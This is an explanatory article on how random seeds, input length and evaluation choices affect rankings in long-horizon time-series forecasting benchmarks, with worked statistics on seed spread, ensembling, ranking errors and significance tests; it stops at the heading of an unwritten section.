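# Random seeds, input length and model size in time-series forecasting benchmarks

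## How a forecasting benchmark produces a ranking

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last month's. Since about 2020, much of the machine-learning research on it has dealt with long horizons, where a model forecasts hundreds of time steps at once. Researchers compare these models on a small set of public datasets. A results table lists each model's average error on each dataset, with the smallest error for each dataset in bold, and researchers usually treat the model with the most bold entries as the new state of the art. How well the table supports that conclusion depends on how the errors were obtained.

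### Windows and splits

A benchmark dataset is one long table of C series, or channels, with shared timestamps. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues) formally defines how a sliding window turns this table into training examples. At position t, the input is the L steps x(t), …, x(t+L−1), and the target is the next H steps, x(t+L), …, x(t+L+H−1). L is the input length, also called the look-back window or context length, and H is the horizon. The window usually moves forward one step at a time, producing a new pair at each position. A stretch of n steps yields n − L − H + 1 pairs, so a longer input leaves slightly fewer training examples. A year of hourly data (8,640 steps, at thirty days a month) gives 8,449 pairs when L and H are both 96, and 7,201 when both are 720.

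The data are split in time order into three parts. A model learns its weights on the first part, the training set. The middle part, the validation set, is used to decide when to stop training and, in principle, which settings to keep. The model is scored on the last part, the test set. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (Sun, Wu and Boning, 2025) explains that a random split would leak future data into training. It also identifies a weakness in using only one validation period. Someone who builds an influenza forecaster at the end of 2020 and chooses the model by its error on 2020 alone is relying on a very unusual year.

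The ETTh1 dataset has a test set of four months of hourly values, or 2,880 steps. The usual code lets the input reach back into the validation months, so only the target has to lie inside the test set. A horizon of H steps therefore gives 2,880 − H + 1 test windows whatever the input length, which is 2,785 windows at a horizon of 96 and 2,161 at a horizon of 720. This means models with different input lengths are evaluated on the same targets. But consecutive windows overlap almost entirely. Only four separate 720-step targets fit into the test set, so the 2,161 windows provide much less evidence than 2,161 independent windows would.

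A bug in widely copied code can also make the score depend on the batch size. According to *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), an audit of the code behind small forecasting models, many repositories inherited a test loader that reads the windows in batches and silently drops the last batch if it is incomplete. Out of 2,785 windows, a batch size of 32 loses one and a batch size of 512 loses 225, which is 8% of the test set. In September 2026, six of the audited repositories still had the bug in their default settings. The maintainers of one of them, xPatch, keep it deliberately to match the published scores of older models, and they point to corrected results elsewhere.

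### Error measures

Before training, the code puts all series on a common scale. Sun and colleagues subtract from each series its mean over the training set, divide by its standard deviation over the training set, and keep those two numbers fixed for the test. With N test windows, C channels, true values y and forecasts ŷ, the two standard measures are

MSE = (1 / NCH) · Σ (ŷ − y)²

MAE = (1 / NCH) · Σ |ŷ − y|

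where the sums run over all windows, channels and steps of the horizon. MSE is the mean squared error and MAE the mean absolute error.

On the rescaled data, a forecast that always equals the training mean would have an MSE of about 1, provided that the test data have the same mean and spread as the training data. In that case, an MSE of 0.37 means that roughly 37% of the variance is unexplained. The test data often differ because the series has drifted since the training period, and scores can then be well above 1. MSE also gives large errors more weight than MAE does. A miss of 2 standard deviations adds 4 to the sum of squared errors and 2 to the sum of absolute errors, so a few large misses can determine which model has the lower MSE without changing the order by MAE.

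### Datasets, horizons and the Informer protocol

Nine datasets recur.

| Dataset | Content | Channels | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | load and oil temperature of two power transformers in China | 7 | 17,420 each | 1 hour |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | the same two transformers, sampled more often | 7 | 69,680 each | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | consumption of individual customers | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
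| Traffic | road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
| Weather | meteorological readings in Germany | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange | exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |
| ILI | patients with influenza-like illness | 7 | 966 | 1 week |

The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, except on ILI, where they are 24, 36, 48 and 60. A horizon of 96 steps is four days on ETTh1 and one day on ETTm1. Each combination of dataset and horizon is a benchmark cell, so the full set has 36 cells. ILI is much smaller than the other datasets. If its last fifth is the test set, a horizon of 60 weeks leaves 134 test windows.

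The four ETT sets and most of the procedure come from *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a Transformer for long horizons. A Transformer is a neural network built around attention, which weighs every piece of the input against every other. Zhou and colleagues collected the electricity-transformer data, split them into 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing, and standardised them. They moved through the test set one step at a time and reported MSE and MAE, with the best value in bold. The bottom row of their table counted wins, and Informer had 32 of 50 in the single-variable comparison.

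Later papers kept this setup but changed its details. The original horizons ranged from 24 to 960 steps. The set that starts at 96 came later, although *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) credits it to Informer. The original Weather data covered nearly 1,600 places in the United States, so Weather scores from 2020 are not comparable with today's. Two other changes matter more here. Zhou and colleagues searched over input lengths from 24 to 720 steps, whereas many later papers fix L at 96, and they averaged each result over five runs, each with a different split between training and validation data.

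### The models

Seven models turn up again and again in the experiments on seeds, input length and size:

- DLinear, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, splits the input into a moving-average trend and a remainder, passes each through a single linear layer and adds the results.
- PatchTST, which Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, cuts each series into overlapping patches of 16 steps and feeds the patches to a Transformer as its tokens.
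- iTransformer makes one token out of the whole input window of a series, and its attention runs across series.
- Crossformer applies attention both along time and across series.
- TimeMixer uses no attention. It splits the series into trend and season at several time scales and mixes the scales with small feedforward networks.
- TimeXer is a Transformer that uses outside series (exogenous variables) to help forecast the series of interest.
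- DUET clusters the data twice, along time and across channels, and, as *RainBalance* (2026) describes it, gives channels with different temporal behaviour different encoders.

The models differ mainly in whether the forecast of one series can draw on the others. Abdelmalak and colleagues define a model as channel-independent if its forecast for channel c, given all channels, equals its forecast given channel c alone. DLinear and PatchTST satisfy this definition. iTransformer, Crossformer, TimeMixer and DUET do not, so they are channel-dependent. A channel-independent model still learns from every series, since all of them share one set of weights, but it ignores the other series when forecasting. The architecture does not always determine which type a model is. Nie and colleagues also trained a PatchTST that mixes channels, and on Traffic at a horizon of 96 its MSE was 0.595, against 0.367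 for the channel-independent version.

### From a score to a bold entry

All of this fits into one expression. The test error is a function

E(m, d, H, L, s, λ, r)

of the model m, the dataset d, the horizon H, the input length L, the model size s, the remaining settings λ (learning rate, batch size, dropout and so on) and the random seed r. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which in turn sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. For a given dataset and horizon, fixing everything except r gives a configuration. Choosing r as well and training once gives a run.

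A results table shows only three of these seven arguments. Its columns are models and its rows are cells, so the reader sees m, d and H. Researchers choose L, s, λ and r beforehand, often differently for each column and sometimes differently within a column. For example, the PatchTST column in Nie and colleagues' paper includes two sizes of network. On most datasets the internal width is 128 with 16 attention heads, but on ILI, ETTh1 and ETTh2 it is 16 with 4 heads, to avoid overfitting. The column header "PatchTST" therefore refers to a family of configurations, and each result below it comes from one of them.

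The numbers may also come from different laboratories. Nie and colleagues took their baseline results from Zeng and colleagues, who had taken many of theirs from an earlier paper. Nie and colleagues did retrain three of the older Transformers at six input lengths each and kept the best result, to avoid understating their performance. This was more than was customary, but it still left one number per model and cell.

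The ETTh1 row at a horizon of 96 in their table is an example of the results that the bolding is based on. FEDformer, the last entry here, is one of the three older Transformers that they retrained.

| Entry | Input length | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST/64 | 512 | 0.370 | 0.400 |
| PatchTST/42 | 336 | 0.375 | 0.399 |
| DLinear | 336 | 0.375 | 0.399 |
| FEDformer | best of six, from 24 to 720 | 0.376 | 0.415 |

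The larger-input PatchTST has the lowest MSE, while the other PatchTST and a model made of two linear layers tie for the lowest MAE. Three of the four MSE values lie within 0.001 of each other, and the whole range is under 2%. The gaps are wider on Traffic at the same horizon, where the four entries score 0.360, 0.367, 0.410 and 0.576, and only a large change in the scores would put FEDformer first.

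In each cell, bold type marks the model with the smallest E, whatever the margin. The win count adds up these marks, so a lead of 0.001 on ETTh1 counts as much as a lead of 0.2 on Traffic. Papers still report win counts. The headline result of *Dual-Context Analog Retrieval for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) is that the new model has the lowest MSE in 22 of 32 cells, against 9 for the strongest competitor. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, who object to the whole exercise as a leaderboard game, print a sample table of three recent methods whose MSEs on ETTm1 at a horizon of 96 are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312. The method with the lowest MSE has the worst MAE of the three.

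The count also depends on which cells it includes. Nie and colleagues have 32 cells because they leave out Exchange, where repeating the last known value does about as well as the best models. The retrieval paper also has 32 cells, but with solar power in place of ILI. Sun and colleagues drop ILI, Weather and Exchange and add solar power, which leaves 28.

Other ways of aggregating keep the size of the gaps. *It's TIME* (2026), which tests models pretrained on other data across 50 datasets, divides each model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast (one that repeats the value from a season earlier) and takes the geometric mean over tasks. Its two leading models score 0.662 and 0.669 on scaled absolute error, so they are close. Their average ranks, which the benchmark also reports, are 2.44 and 3.15 and don't show how close the errors are.

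None of these summaries adds information about the arguments that the table leaves out. Some papers do report variation across seeds. Sun and colleagues, for example, train every model ten times and print the mean and standard deviation. Usually, though, each entry is a single value of E, so a claim that one model forecasts better than another rests on one value for each model, and nobody has measured how E varies with the omitted arguments. Such a table doesn't show whether the model with the bold entry would still have won if everyone had used another seed, another input length, the best input length for each model, or larger or smaller networks.

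## What a random seed changes and how far scores move

Of all the arguments that a results table leaves out, the seed is the only one that nobody has a reason to prefer. A user may want a shorter input or a smaller network, but no user wants seed 2021 rather than seed 2022. Any movement of the test error with the seed is therefore noise. For R runs of one configuration, with test errors E₁, …, E_R and mean Ē, the usual estimate of that noise is

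seed spread = √( Σ (Eᵢ − Ē)² / (R − 1) )

### What the seed controls

The seed determines the random numbers used in at least three steps of training a forecaster. First, the code fills the weight matrices with small random values. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training set), it shuffles the windows, which determines which ones share a batch and the order in which the batches update the weights. At every update, dropout sets a random subset of the network's internal values to zero, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them.

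The seed changes the path that training takes, but not which forecasts the model can make. A nonlinear network has many different sets of weights with almost the same training error, so different seeds can lead to different weights. The seed should matter less for DLinear, because fitting it by squared error is a least-squares problem with no separate local minima. Runs that train for long enough should therefore end up close together.

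Two different models trained with the same seed can still start from different weights and see their batches in a different order. In PyTorch, the software library behind most of these models, weight initialization and shuffling share one random number generator by default. A model with an extra layer draws more numbers before the first shuffle, so its batches come in a different order. A PatchTST run and an iTransformer run that both use seed 2021 are therefore about as unrelated as if they had used different seeds.

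### What varies with the seed fixed

Two runs with the same seed and code can still differ, because computer arithmetic rounds in a way that depends on the order of operations. In standard 32-bit precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order changes from run to run. The differences are normally tiny, around one part in ten million, but each update builds on the last, so thousands of updates can turn a rounding difference into visibly different weights. Rounding is much coarser in the 16-bit formats used to speed up training.

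PyTorch has a deterministic mode that removes most of this variation on a single machine but usually slows training. It does not make results match across GPU types or software versions, and research groups often use whatever hardware is free. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2025) lists four GPU models for its experiments. The team also retrained competing models under a matched time limit, in which a faster card may complete more epochs. If runs of one configuration used different cards, the spread in their scores reflects hardware as well as the seed.

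### From different weights to different test errors

Three features of the benchmarks make it less likely that models with different weights will produce the same forecasts on the test set.

The amount of training data is one reason the seed affects scores more on some datasets than on others. With an input length of 96 and a horizon of 720, ETTh1 yields 7,825 training windows (pairs of input and target) and Weather yields 36,072. Weather also has 21 channels to ETTh1's 7, so a channel-independent model gets about fourteen times as many single-series examples from it. With less data, more of the learned function depends on the seed. ETTm1 has four times as many windows as ETTh1, but they come from the same electrical transformer over the same twelve months, so the extra windows add detail but no second year of data.

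Two runs that fit the training data equally well can produce different forecasts when the series drifts between the training and test periods. Suppose that in the training months the load at a given hour yesterday always equalled the load at that hour a week ago. A run that copies yesterday's value and a run that copies last week's value then fit equally well. If the two values differ in the test months, with 1.0 yesterday and 0.4 a week ago, the first run forecasts 1.0 and the second 0.4. Real series are never this regular, but neighbouring and seasonal values are strongly correlated in all of these datasets, so many different ways of weighting them fit the training data almost equally well.

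Early stopping also makes scores vary between seeds. The training code measures the validation error after each epoch, stops when it hasn't improved for a few epochs, and keeps the weights from the best one. On ETTh1 the validation period is as short as the test period, so it too holds only four separate 720-step targets. The validation curve is often nearly flat around its minimum, so a tiny difference decides which epoch's weights are kept. Suppose one seed has its lowest validation error after epoch 2 and another after epoch 5, each by a margin of 0.001. The test error may change by much more than 0.001 between those epochs, because the test months differ from the validation months.

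### Measured spreads

Few papers vary only the seed and report the result for each horizon. Abeywickrama and colleagues do so for their model EntroPE, a channel-independent Transformer that starts a new patch wherever the next value is hard to predict. They used seeds 2021 to 2025 at an input length of 96, with the same width, depth, learning rate and patching threshold for all datasets. The table gives the standard deviation of the test MSE over the five runs.

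| Dataset | H = 96 | H = 192 | H = 336 | H = 720 | Mean MSE at H = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.468 |
| ETTh2 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.442 |
| ETTm1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.473 |
| ETTm2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.432 |
| Weather | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.346 |

Weather's spread never exceeds 0.001 at any horizon, while the spreads for the four transformer datasets are mostly between 0.003 and 0.013. The number of windows can't fully explain the difference, because ETTm1 has nearly as many as Weather. Weather's larger number of channels probably helps, both in training and because the test score averages over 21 series instead of 7.

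The spread is also largest at horizon 720 on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm2, though not on ETTm1, partly because the errors themselves are larger. On ETTm2 the spread more than triples from the shortest horizon to the longest, but as a share of the mean MSE it only rises from 1.6% to 2.3%. On ETTh1 the share rises from 1.0% to 2.8%, so larger errors don't fully explain the increase there. Another plausible reason is that a forecast 720 hours ahead depends heavily on the level the predicted series returns to, and a slightly different level adds error at hundreds of steps in a row.

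Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.013 from five runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true value anywhere from about 0.008 to 0.037. Two standard deviations, each from five runs, must differ by a factor of about three before chance is an unlikely explanation. Weather differs by more than that from nearly every other entry in the table. The increase with horizon is slightly more than that on ETTh1 and ETTm2 but less on ETTh2, so the evidence for a difference between datasets is stronger than the evidence for an effect of horizon.

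Tang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *ORANGETREE*, found a similar contrast with a very different model. OrangeTree arranges linear layers in a tree so that one model can handle several input lengths and horizons. For the seed test, however, they trained a separate model for each horizon, using an input length of 96 and five seeds on each of three datasets. The standard deviation of MSE, averaged over the four horizons, was 0.008 on ETTh1, which they note is relatively small, and 0.001 on both ETTm1 and Weather. Their main results use one fixed seed. On ETTh1 that seed gave an MSE of 0.428, about half a standard deviation better than the five-seed mean of 0.432. They report no standard deviations for the competing models.

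Averaging over horizons makes the noise look smaller. If the errors at the four horizons vary independently, with spreads σ₁ to σ₄, the spread of their average is

¼ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

The formula gives 0.0036 for EntroPE on ETTh1, although the spread at horizon 720 alone is 0.013. Abeywickrama and colleagues ran a separate experiment that can be used to check the formula. They tuned settings for each dataset and horizon, used three seeds, and averaged over horizons before taking the standard deviation. Their result for EntroPE was 0.004 on ETTh1 and 0.003 on ETTm1, where the formula also gives 0.003. The noise in a single benchmark cell is therefore likely to be larger than a horizon-averaged spread suggests, often two to four times as large.

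The same experiment covered four other models: iTransformer, TimeMosaic (a Transformer with patches of varying length), CALF (which adapts a language model to time series) and HDMixer (a feedforward network with adjustable patches). The next table compares the ranges across these five models with OrangeTree's figures and those from a third paper.

| Dataset | OrangeTree, L = 96, five seeds | EntroPE and four others, L = 96, three seeds | TimeFT and three others, L = 320 |
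|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.008 | 0.002–0.004 | 0.005–0.009 |
| ETTh2 | – | 0.002–0.005 | 0.003–0.008 |
| ETTm1 | 0.001 | 0.001–0.004 | 0.004–0.007 |
| ETTm2 | – | 0.001–0.002 | 0.003–0.009 |
| Weather | 0.001 | at most 0.001 | 0.003–0.005 |
| Electricity | – | at most 0.001 | 0.003–0.007 |
| Solar power | – | 0.001–0.011 | – |
| Traffic | – | one seed only | 0.003–0.009 |

In the middle column, scores on Weather and Electricity again vary little between seeds. A large dataset doesn't guarantee a small spread, though. On the solar power data, four models have a spread of 0.003 or less, but HDMixer has 0.011. HDMixer's spread in MAE on the same data is only 0.001. A few very large errors in a run could explain the difference, because MSE magnifies them by squaring.

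The last column comes from *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces TimeFT, a method that cuts a series into tokens by frequency before passing it to PatchTST. Tian, Jin and colleagues compared TimeFT with EntroPE, TimeMosaic and PhaseFormer, which builds its tokens from every S-th time step, and concluded that the methods are about equally robust to the seed. Their numbers show hardly any pattern by dataset and conflict with the other measurements. EntroPE on Weather has a spread of 0.005 in their tests and at most 0.001 in its developers' own.

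The longer input, different settings or different hardware might account for some of that. The table also doesn't define its ± values, which may not be standard deviations, or give the number of seeds, though the paper's checklist mentions three repetitions. The EntroPE and OrangeTree experiments deserve more weight for the pattern by dataset because they are better documented. All three papers support a seed effect on the order of a few thousandths of MSE, or roughly 1% to 3% of the score on the transformer datasets.

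Seed variation is large enough to reward selective reporting. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of five runs has an MSE 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average. For the cell with a standard deviation of 0.013, reporting only the best run would lower the MSE by about 0.015 with no change to the model. Abeywickrama and colleagues now average their main results over three seeds, but they still reproduce an earlier comparison that used EntroPE's best seed and took many of the competitors' scores from another paper.

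### When more data does not reduce the spread

The spread may not always shrink as the training set grows, as a much larger experiment outside forecasting suggests. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied Bayesian deep learning, where a network predicts a whole probability distribution, on six regression datasets. They trained each method on 10 to 2,000 examples and repeated every setting 50 times. They scored the predictions with the CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), which compares the predicted distribution with the outcome and reduces to the absolute error when the prediction is a single number.

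For two methods that get their uncertainty from random dropout or random weights, the variance of the score usually fell smoothly with more data. For networks that directly output a mean and a variance, the score's variance could rise again to a peak. On Kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset, Zhan and colleagues found the peak at 500 examples whether they used 20, 30 or 50 repetitions. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul, the typical error of a single run at the peak was 93.6% of the 50-run mean, and a single run had a 5.9% chance of falling within 10% of that mean. By comparison, the largest relative spread for EntroPE is 2.8%.

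The likely culprit is the loss function. For a predicted mean μ and variance σ², these networks minimise

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The loss divides the squared error by the network's own variance estimate, so a run that becomes overconfident in some region gets very large, unstable updates. The irregularities shrank substantially when Zhan and colleagues used a modified loss that counteracts this weighting. Forecasters that output a Gaussian distribution share this mechanism. The standard benchmark models output one number per step and train on squared or absolute error, so they lack it and may not show the same peaks.

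Zhan and colleagues also drew a new training set for every repetition, so their variance combines the effect of the data with that of initialisation and training. The five runs behind each Informer score mix these effects in a similar way, because Zhou and colleagues changed the split between training and validation data each time. Both figures therefore reflect how a method would do if someone repeated the whole exercise, rather than the effect of the seed alone.

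### Spread in scores and spread in predictions

Two runs can have the same test error but make different forecasts. If the true value is 10 and the runs forecast 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, even though the forecasts are 4 apart. A small seed spread on Weather therefore shows that the runs have similar total errors, but they may still make different forecasts.

The disagreement matters as soon as someone averages the runs. Let M runs make forecasts f₁, …, f_M of a value y, and let f̄ be their mean. Each error splits into two parts:

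fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the M runs produces a cross term, 2(f̄ − y) · (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄). This is zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. What remains is

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. This holds exactly at every point, without assuming independence or normality, so it also holds for the MSE over the test set.

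Suppose the true value is 1.0 and two runs forecast 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. The average forecast is 0.9, and its squared error is 0.01, lower than that of either run. Each forecast is 0.3 from the average, so the variance is 0.09, and 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, which matches the identity. If the runs forecast 1.2 and 1.6 instead, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.04. The average forecast then has a squared error of 0.16, which is better than the mean error of the two runs but much worse than the error of the better run. Averaging therefore protects against a bad run but can still score worse than the best one.

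Averaging the forecasts of two runs lowers MSE, relative to the mean of their individual MSEs, by the variance between the forecasts, which is a quarter of their squared difference. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.2 on the standardised scale, averaging lowers MSE by 0.01, even if the two runs' individual scores agree to three decimals.

### Why an ensemble is not a run

An ensemble over seeds is a set of runs of one configuration whose forecasts someone averages. Let v be the variance of the forecasts across all possible seeds, averaged over the test set. A set of M runs captures on average a fraction 1 − 1/M of it, so

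expected MSE of the ensemble = expected MSE of one run − (1 − 1/M) · v

Averaging two runs gives half of the possible gain, five runs give 80% and ten give 90%. If the possible gain v is 0.01, a five-run ensemble has an advantage of 0.008 over a single run of the same model. The gap between the best PatchTST result and FEDformer in Nie and colleagues' table was 0.006 on ETTh1 at a horizon of 96. If such a table compared an ensemble of one model with single runs of the others, the ensemble could come first because of averaging alone.

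"Averaging five runs" can mean either a mean score or an ensemble. A mean score averages the runs' errors and estimates the error of a single run, while an ensemble averages their forecasts and then computes one error. The identity implies that the ensemble's error is never larger than the mean score. The same inequality holds for MAE, but averaging two forecasts brings the absolute error below the average of their absolute errors only where they fall on opposite sides of the true value. A fair comparison sets single runs against single runs, or ensembles against ensembles of the same size, because an ensemble of M models also takes M times as much compute to train and to use.

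Ensembles have a long history in forecasting and are a perfectly good method. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) reported the main results of *N-BEATS*, a deep feedforward forecaster, using the median forecast of 180 networks. The networks differed in random initialisation, loss function (three kinds) and input length (two to seven times the horizon). The identity above applies to a mean, not a median, but the reason for the gain is much the same. They compared N-BEATS with the leading entries in the M4 forecasting competition, which also combined several models. Comparing the N-BEATS ensemble with one run of a newer network, however, would reveal little about the two architectures.

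A single model can also use averaging internally, where it is harder to notice. *ReNF* (2026) starts from a theoretical argument for combining several neural forecasts and applies it to a simple feedforward network for long horizons. The method also smooths the network's weights during training. This can remove some of the same noise as averaging forecasts across seeds, but the identity for averaged forecasts doesn't give the size of the gain, because the smoothing averages weights within one run. Measuring how much of an improvement comes from the architecture would require giving the competing models the same smoothing.

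## How seed noise reorders the winners

A seed spread of a few thousandths matters only when models are about that close together. Suppose that on one benchmark cell, model A has a true mean MSE of 0.420 and model B has 0.424, where the true mean is the average over all possible seeds. A is better by 0.004, or about 1%. Suppose also that each model has a seed spread of 0.006 and that their scores are independent and normally distributed. This spread is realistic. It falls within the range that Abeywickrama and colleagues measured on the ETT datasets, and *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports spreads over ten seeds, most of which lie between 0.001 and 0.01.

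### One run of each model

The score of one B run minus the score of one A run is 0.004 on average. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of this difference is √(0.006² + 0.006²) = 0.0085. B looks better when the difference is negative, which means it is more than 0.004 / 0.0085 = 0.47 standard deviations below its mean. A table with one run per model therefore puts A and B in the wrong order 32% of the time.

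Averaging the scores of R runs per model divides the standard deviation by √R. For a true gap δ and a seed spread σ,

P(wrong order) = Φ( −(δ/σ) · √(R/2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error rate falls to 15% with five runs per model and to 7% with ten.

The 32% chance that a single run gives the wrong order also affects how stable a results table is. If a second team repeats the comparison with new seeds, the two teams disagree when exactly one of them gets the wrong order, which has a probability of 2 × 0.32 × 0.68, or 43%. Across comparisons like this one, almost half of the bold entries would change from one team's table to the other's.

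The best model comes first less often when it has more competitors. If A is compared with three models that all have B's true mean, and each model is run once, A has the lowest score in only 45% of tables. With nine such competitors, that falls to 24%. The winning score is also better on average than the winner's true mean, because a model is more likely to win when its run was lucky. Someone who reruns the winner will therefore usually get a worse result.

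### How many seeds a small gap needs

Ranking two models correctly is a weaker requirement than showing that the difference between them is real. The usual standard for showing a real difference is a test with a 5% significance level and 80% power. Such a test finds a difference between two equally good models 5% of the time and detects a real difference of a given size 80% of the time.

The standard error of the difference between two means of R runs is SE = σ · √(2/R). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 · SE. The observed gap varies around δ, and it stays above δ − 0.84 · SE in 80% of experiments. So the test has 80% power when δ − 0.84 · SE = 1.96 · SE, or δ = 2.80 · SE. Substituting for SE and solving for R gives

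R = 2 · 2.80² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

In the example, σ/δ is 1.5, so R is 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs of each model. The next table gives the results of both formulas for other gaps, with a seed spread of 0.006.

| True gap | Wrong order, one run each | Wrong order, means of five | Wrong order, means of ten | Runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 41% | 30% | 23% | 142 |
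| 0.004 | 32% | 15% | 7% | 36 |
| 0.006 | 24% | 6% | 1% | 16 |
| 0.012 | 8% | 0.1% | below 0.1% | 4 |

The run counts in the last column apply when the spread is already known. If it is estimated from the same runs, the larger counts rise by about one and the count of 4 rises to about 6.

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Training each of two models 36 times in each of 32 cells takes 2,304 runs, which is feasible for small networks but far more than papers usually report. With five runs per model, the test would detect the gap of 0.004 less than 20% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore likely even though A is better, and it doesn't show that the models are equal.

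### Reporting the best run

Reporting only the best of several runs biases the score as well as adding noise. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of n scores is, on average, a known number of standard deviations below the mean.

| Runs of B | Expected best, in spreads below the mean | Expected best MSE of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4240 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4206 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4189 |
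| 5 | 1.16 | 0.4170 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.4148 |

A's expected score from a single run is 0.420. The best of two runs of B is expected to be slightly worse, but the best of three is expected to be 0.001 lower than A's score and beats a single run of A 55% of the time. This can happen without bad faith, because a team that develops B will run it many times and may train A just once or copy A's score from an earlier paper.

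Giving both models three runs and comparing the best run of each removes this advantage when the spreads are equal. But it wastes information, so it gets the order wrong 26% of the time, against 21% when comparing the means of the same runs. When the spreads are unequal, it also favours the more erratic model. If B's spread were 0.012, its best of three would average 0.4138 and A's 0.4149, so B would look better even though its typical run is worse.

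The choice of summary statistic can change a ranking outside forecasting too. *The FID Lottery* (2026) scores the quality of ten sets of images from each of 25 training runs of one image generator. In these 250 scores, the run with the best average is different from the run with the best single score.

### Welch's test

Welch's test asks whether the gap between two means is large compared with the noise in both. Student's older t-test assumes that the two models have the same spread, which is a poor assumption when one of them is linear and barely reacts to the seed. Welch's version estimates each spread separately. With R_A and R_B runs, means Ē_A and Ē_B, and measured spreads s_A and s_B,

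t = (Ē_B − Ē_A) / √( s_A²/R_A + s_B²/R_B )

The threshold for t depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much data stands behind the estimated noise:

ν = ( s_A²/R_A + s_B²/R_B )² / [ (s_A²/R_A)²/(R_A − 1) + (s_B²/R_B)²/(R_B − 1) ]

Suppose that five runs of each model reproduce the true means and spreads exactly. The standard error of the gap is then 0.0038, and t is 1.05 with 8 degrees of freedom, well below the 5% threshold of 2.31 (p = 0.32). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.005 to 0.013. To be significant, the observed gap would have to reach about 0.0088, more than twice its true size. Significant results from five-run comparisons of such close models therefore tend to exaggerate the difference.

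If the measured spreads were 0.002 and 0.012 instead, nearly all the noise would come from one model's five runs, so ν would fall to 4.2 and the threshold would rise to about 2.7.

The formula also needs at least two runs of each model, so it cannot be applied to the common table that reports five seeds for the new model and one for each competitor. The OrangeTree results are an example. On ETTh1, as Tang and colleagues point out, the model's five-seed mean stays ahead of the best competitor. But the lead of 0.006 is smaller than OrangeTree's spread of 0.008. If the competitor varies as much, the standard error of the difference is 0.008 · √(1/5 + 1) = 0.0088, so the lead is less than one standard error. On ETTm1 and Weather, the leads are 0.011 and 0.008, and the spread is 0.001. The same calculation puts those leads at about ten and seven standard errors, far more than seed noise could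 explain.

### When sharing seeds helps

Researchers often give all models the same list of seeds, and it is tempting to compare them seed by seed. A paired test takes the difference at each seed and asks whether the average difference is zero. The variance of that average is

( σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 · cov(A, B) ) / R

where cov(A, B) is the covariance of the two models' scores at the same seed. Pairing reduces the noise only if this term is positive, meaning that a seed that is bad for one model tends to be bad for the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives this condition for simulated economies with learning agents, where the seed fixes the simulated environment as well as the training, and two policies often do well or badly together.

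Two different forecasting architectures usually have no such link, since the same seed gives them different weights and batches. Their covariance should therefore be close to zero, in which case pairing slightly reduces precision. Five pairs leave 4 degrees of freedom instead of 8, which raises the critical t-value from 2.31 to 2.78 and widens the confidence interval by 20%.

Sharing seeds helps when the seed controls something that affects both models. It may set a random split between training and validation data, as in the original Informer experiments. If the models differ only in the loss function, the same seed also gives them the same initial weights and batches. When the two models' scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, the example needs 18 pairs instead of 36 runs of each model.

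Sharing seeds between two models doesn't change either model's own spread, so the paired scores provide an estimate of the covariance, and therefore of the gain from sharing. With only three or five pairs, that estimate is very poor. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), a study of factory and call-centre simulations, repeats a textbook warning that the gain from shared random numbers can only be checked by rerunning everything without them, which seems too strict for this use.

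### Three seeds on 14 datasets

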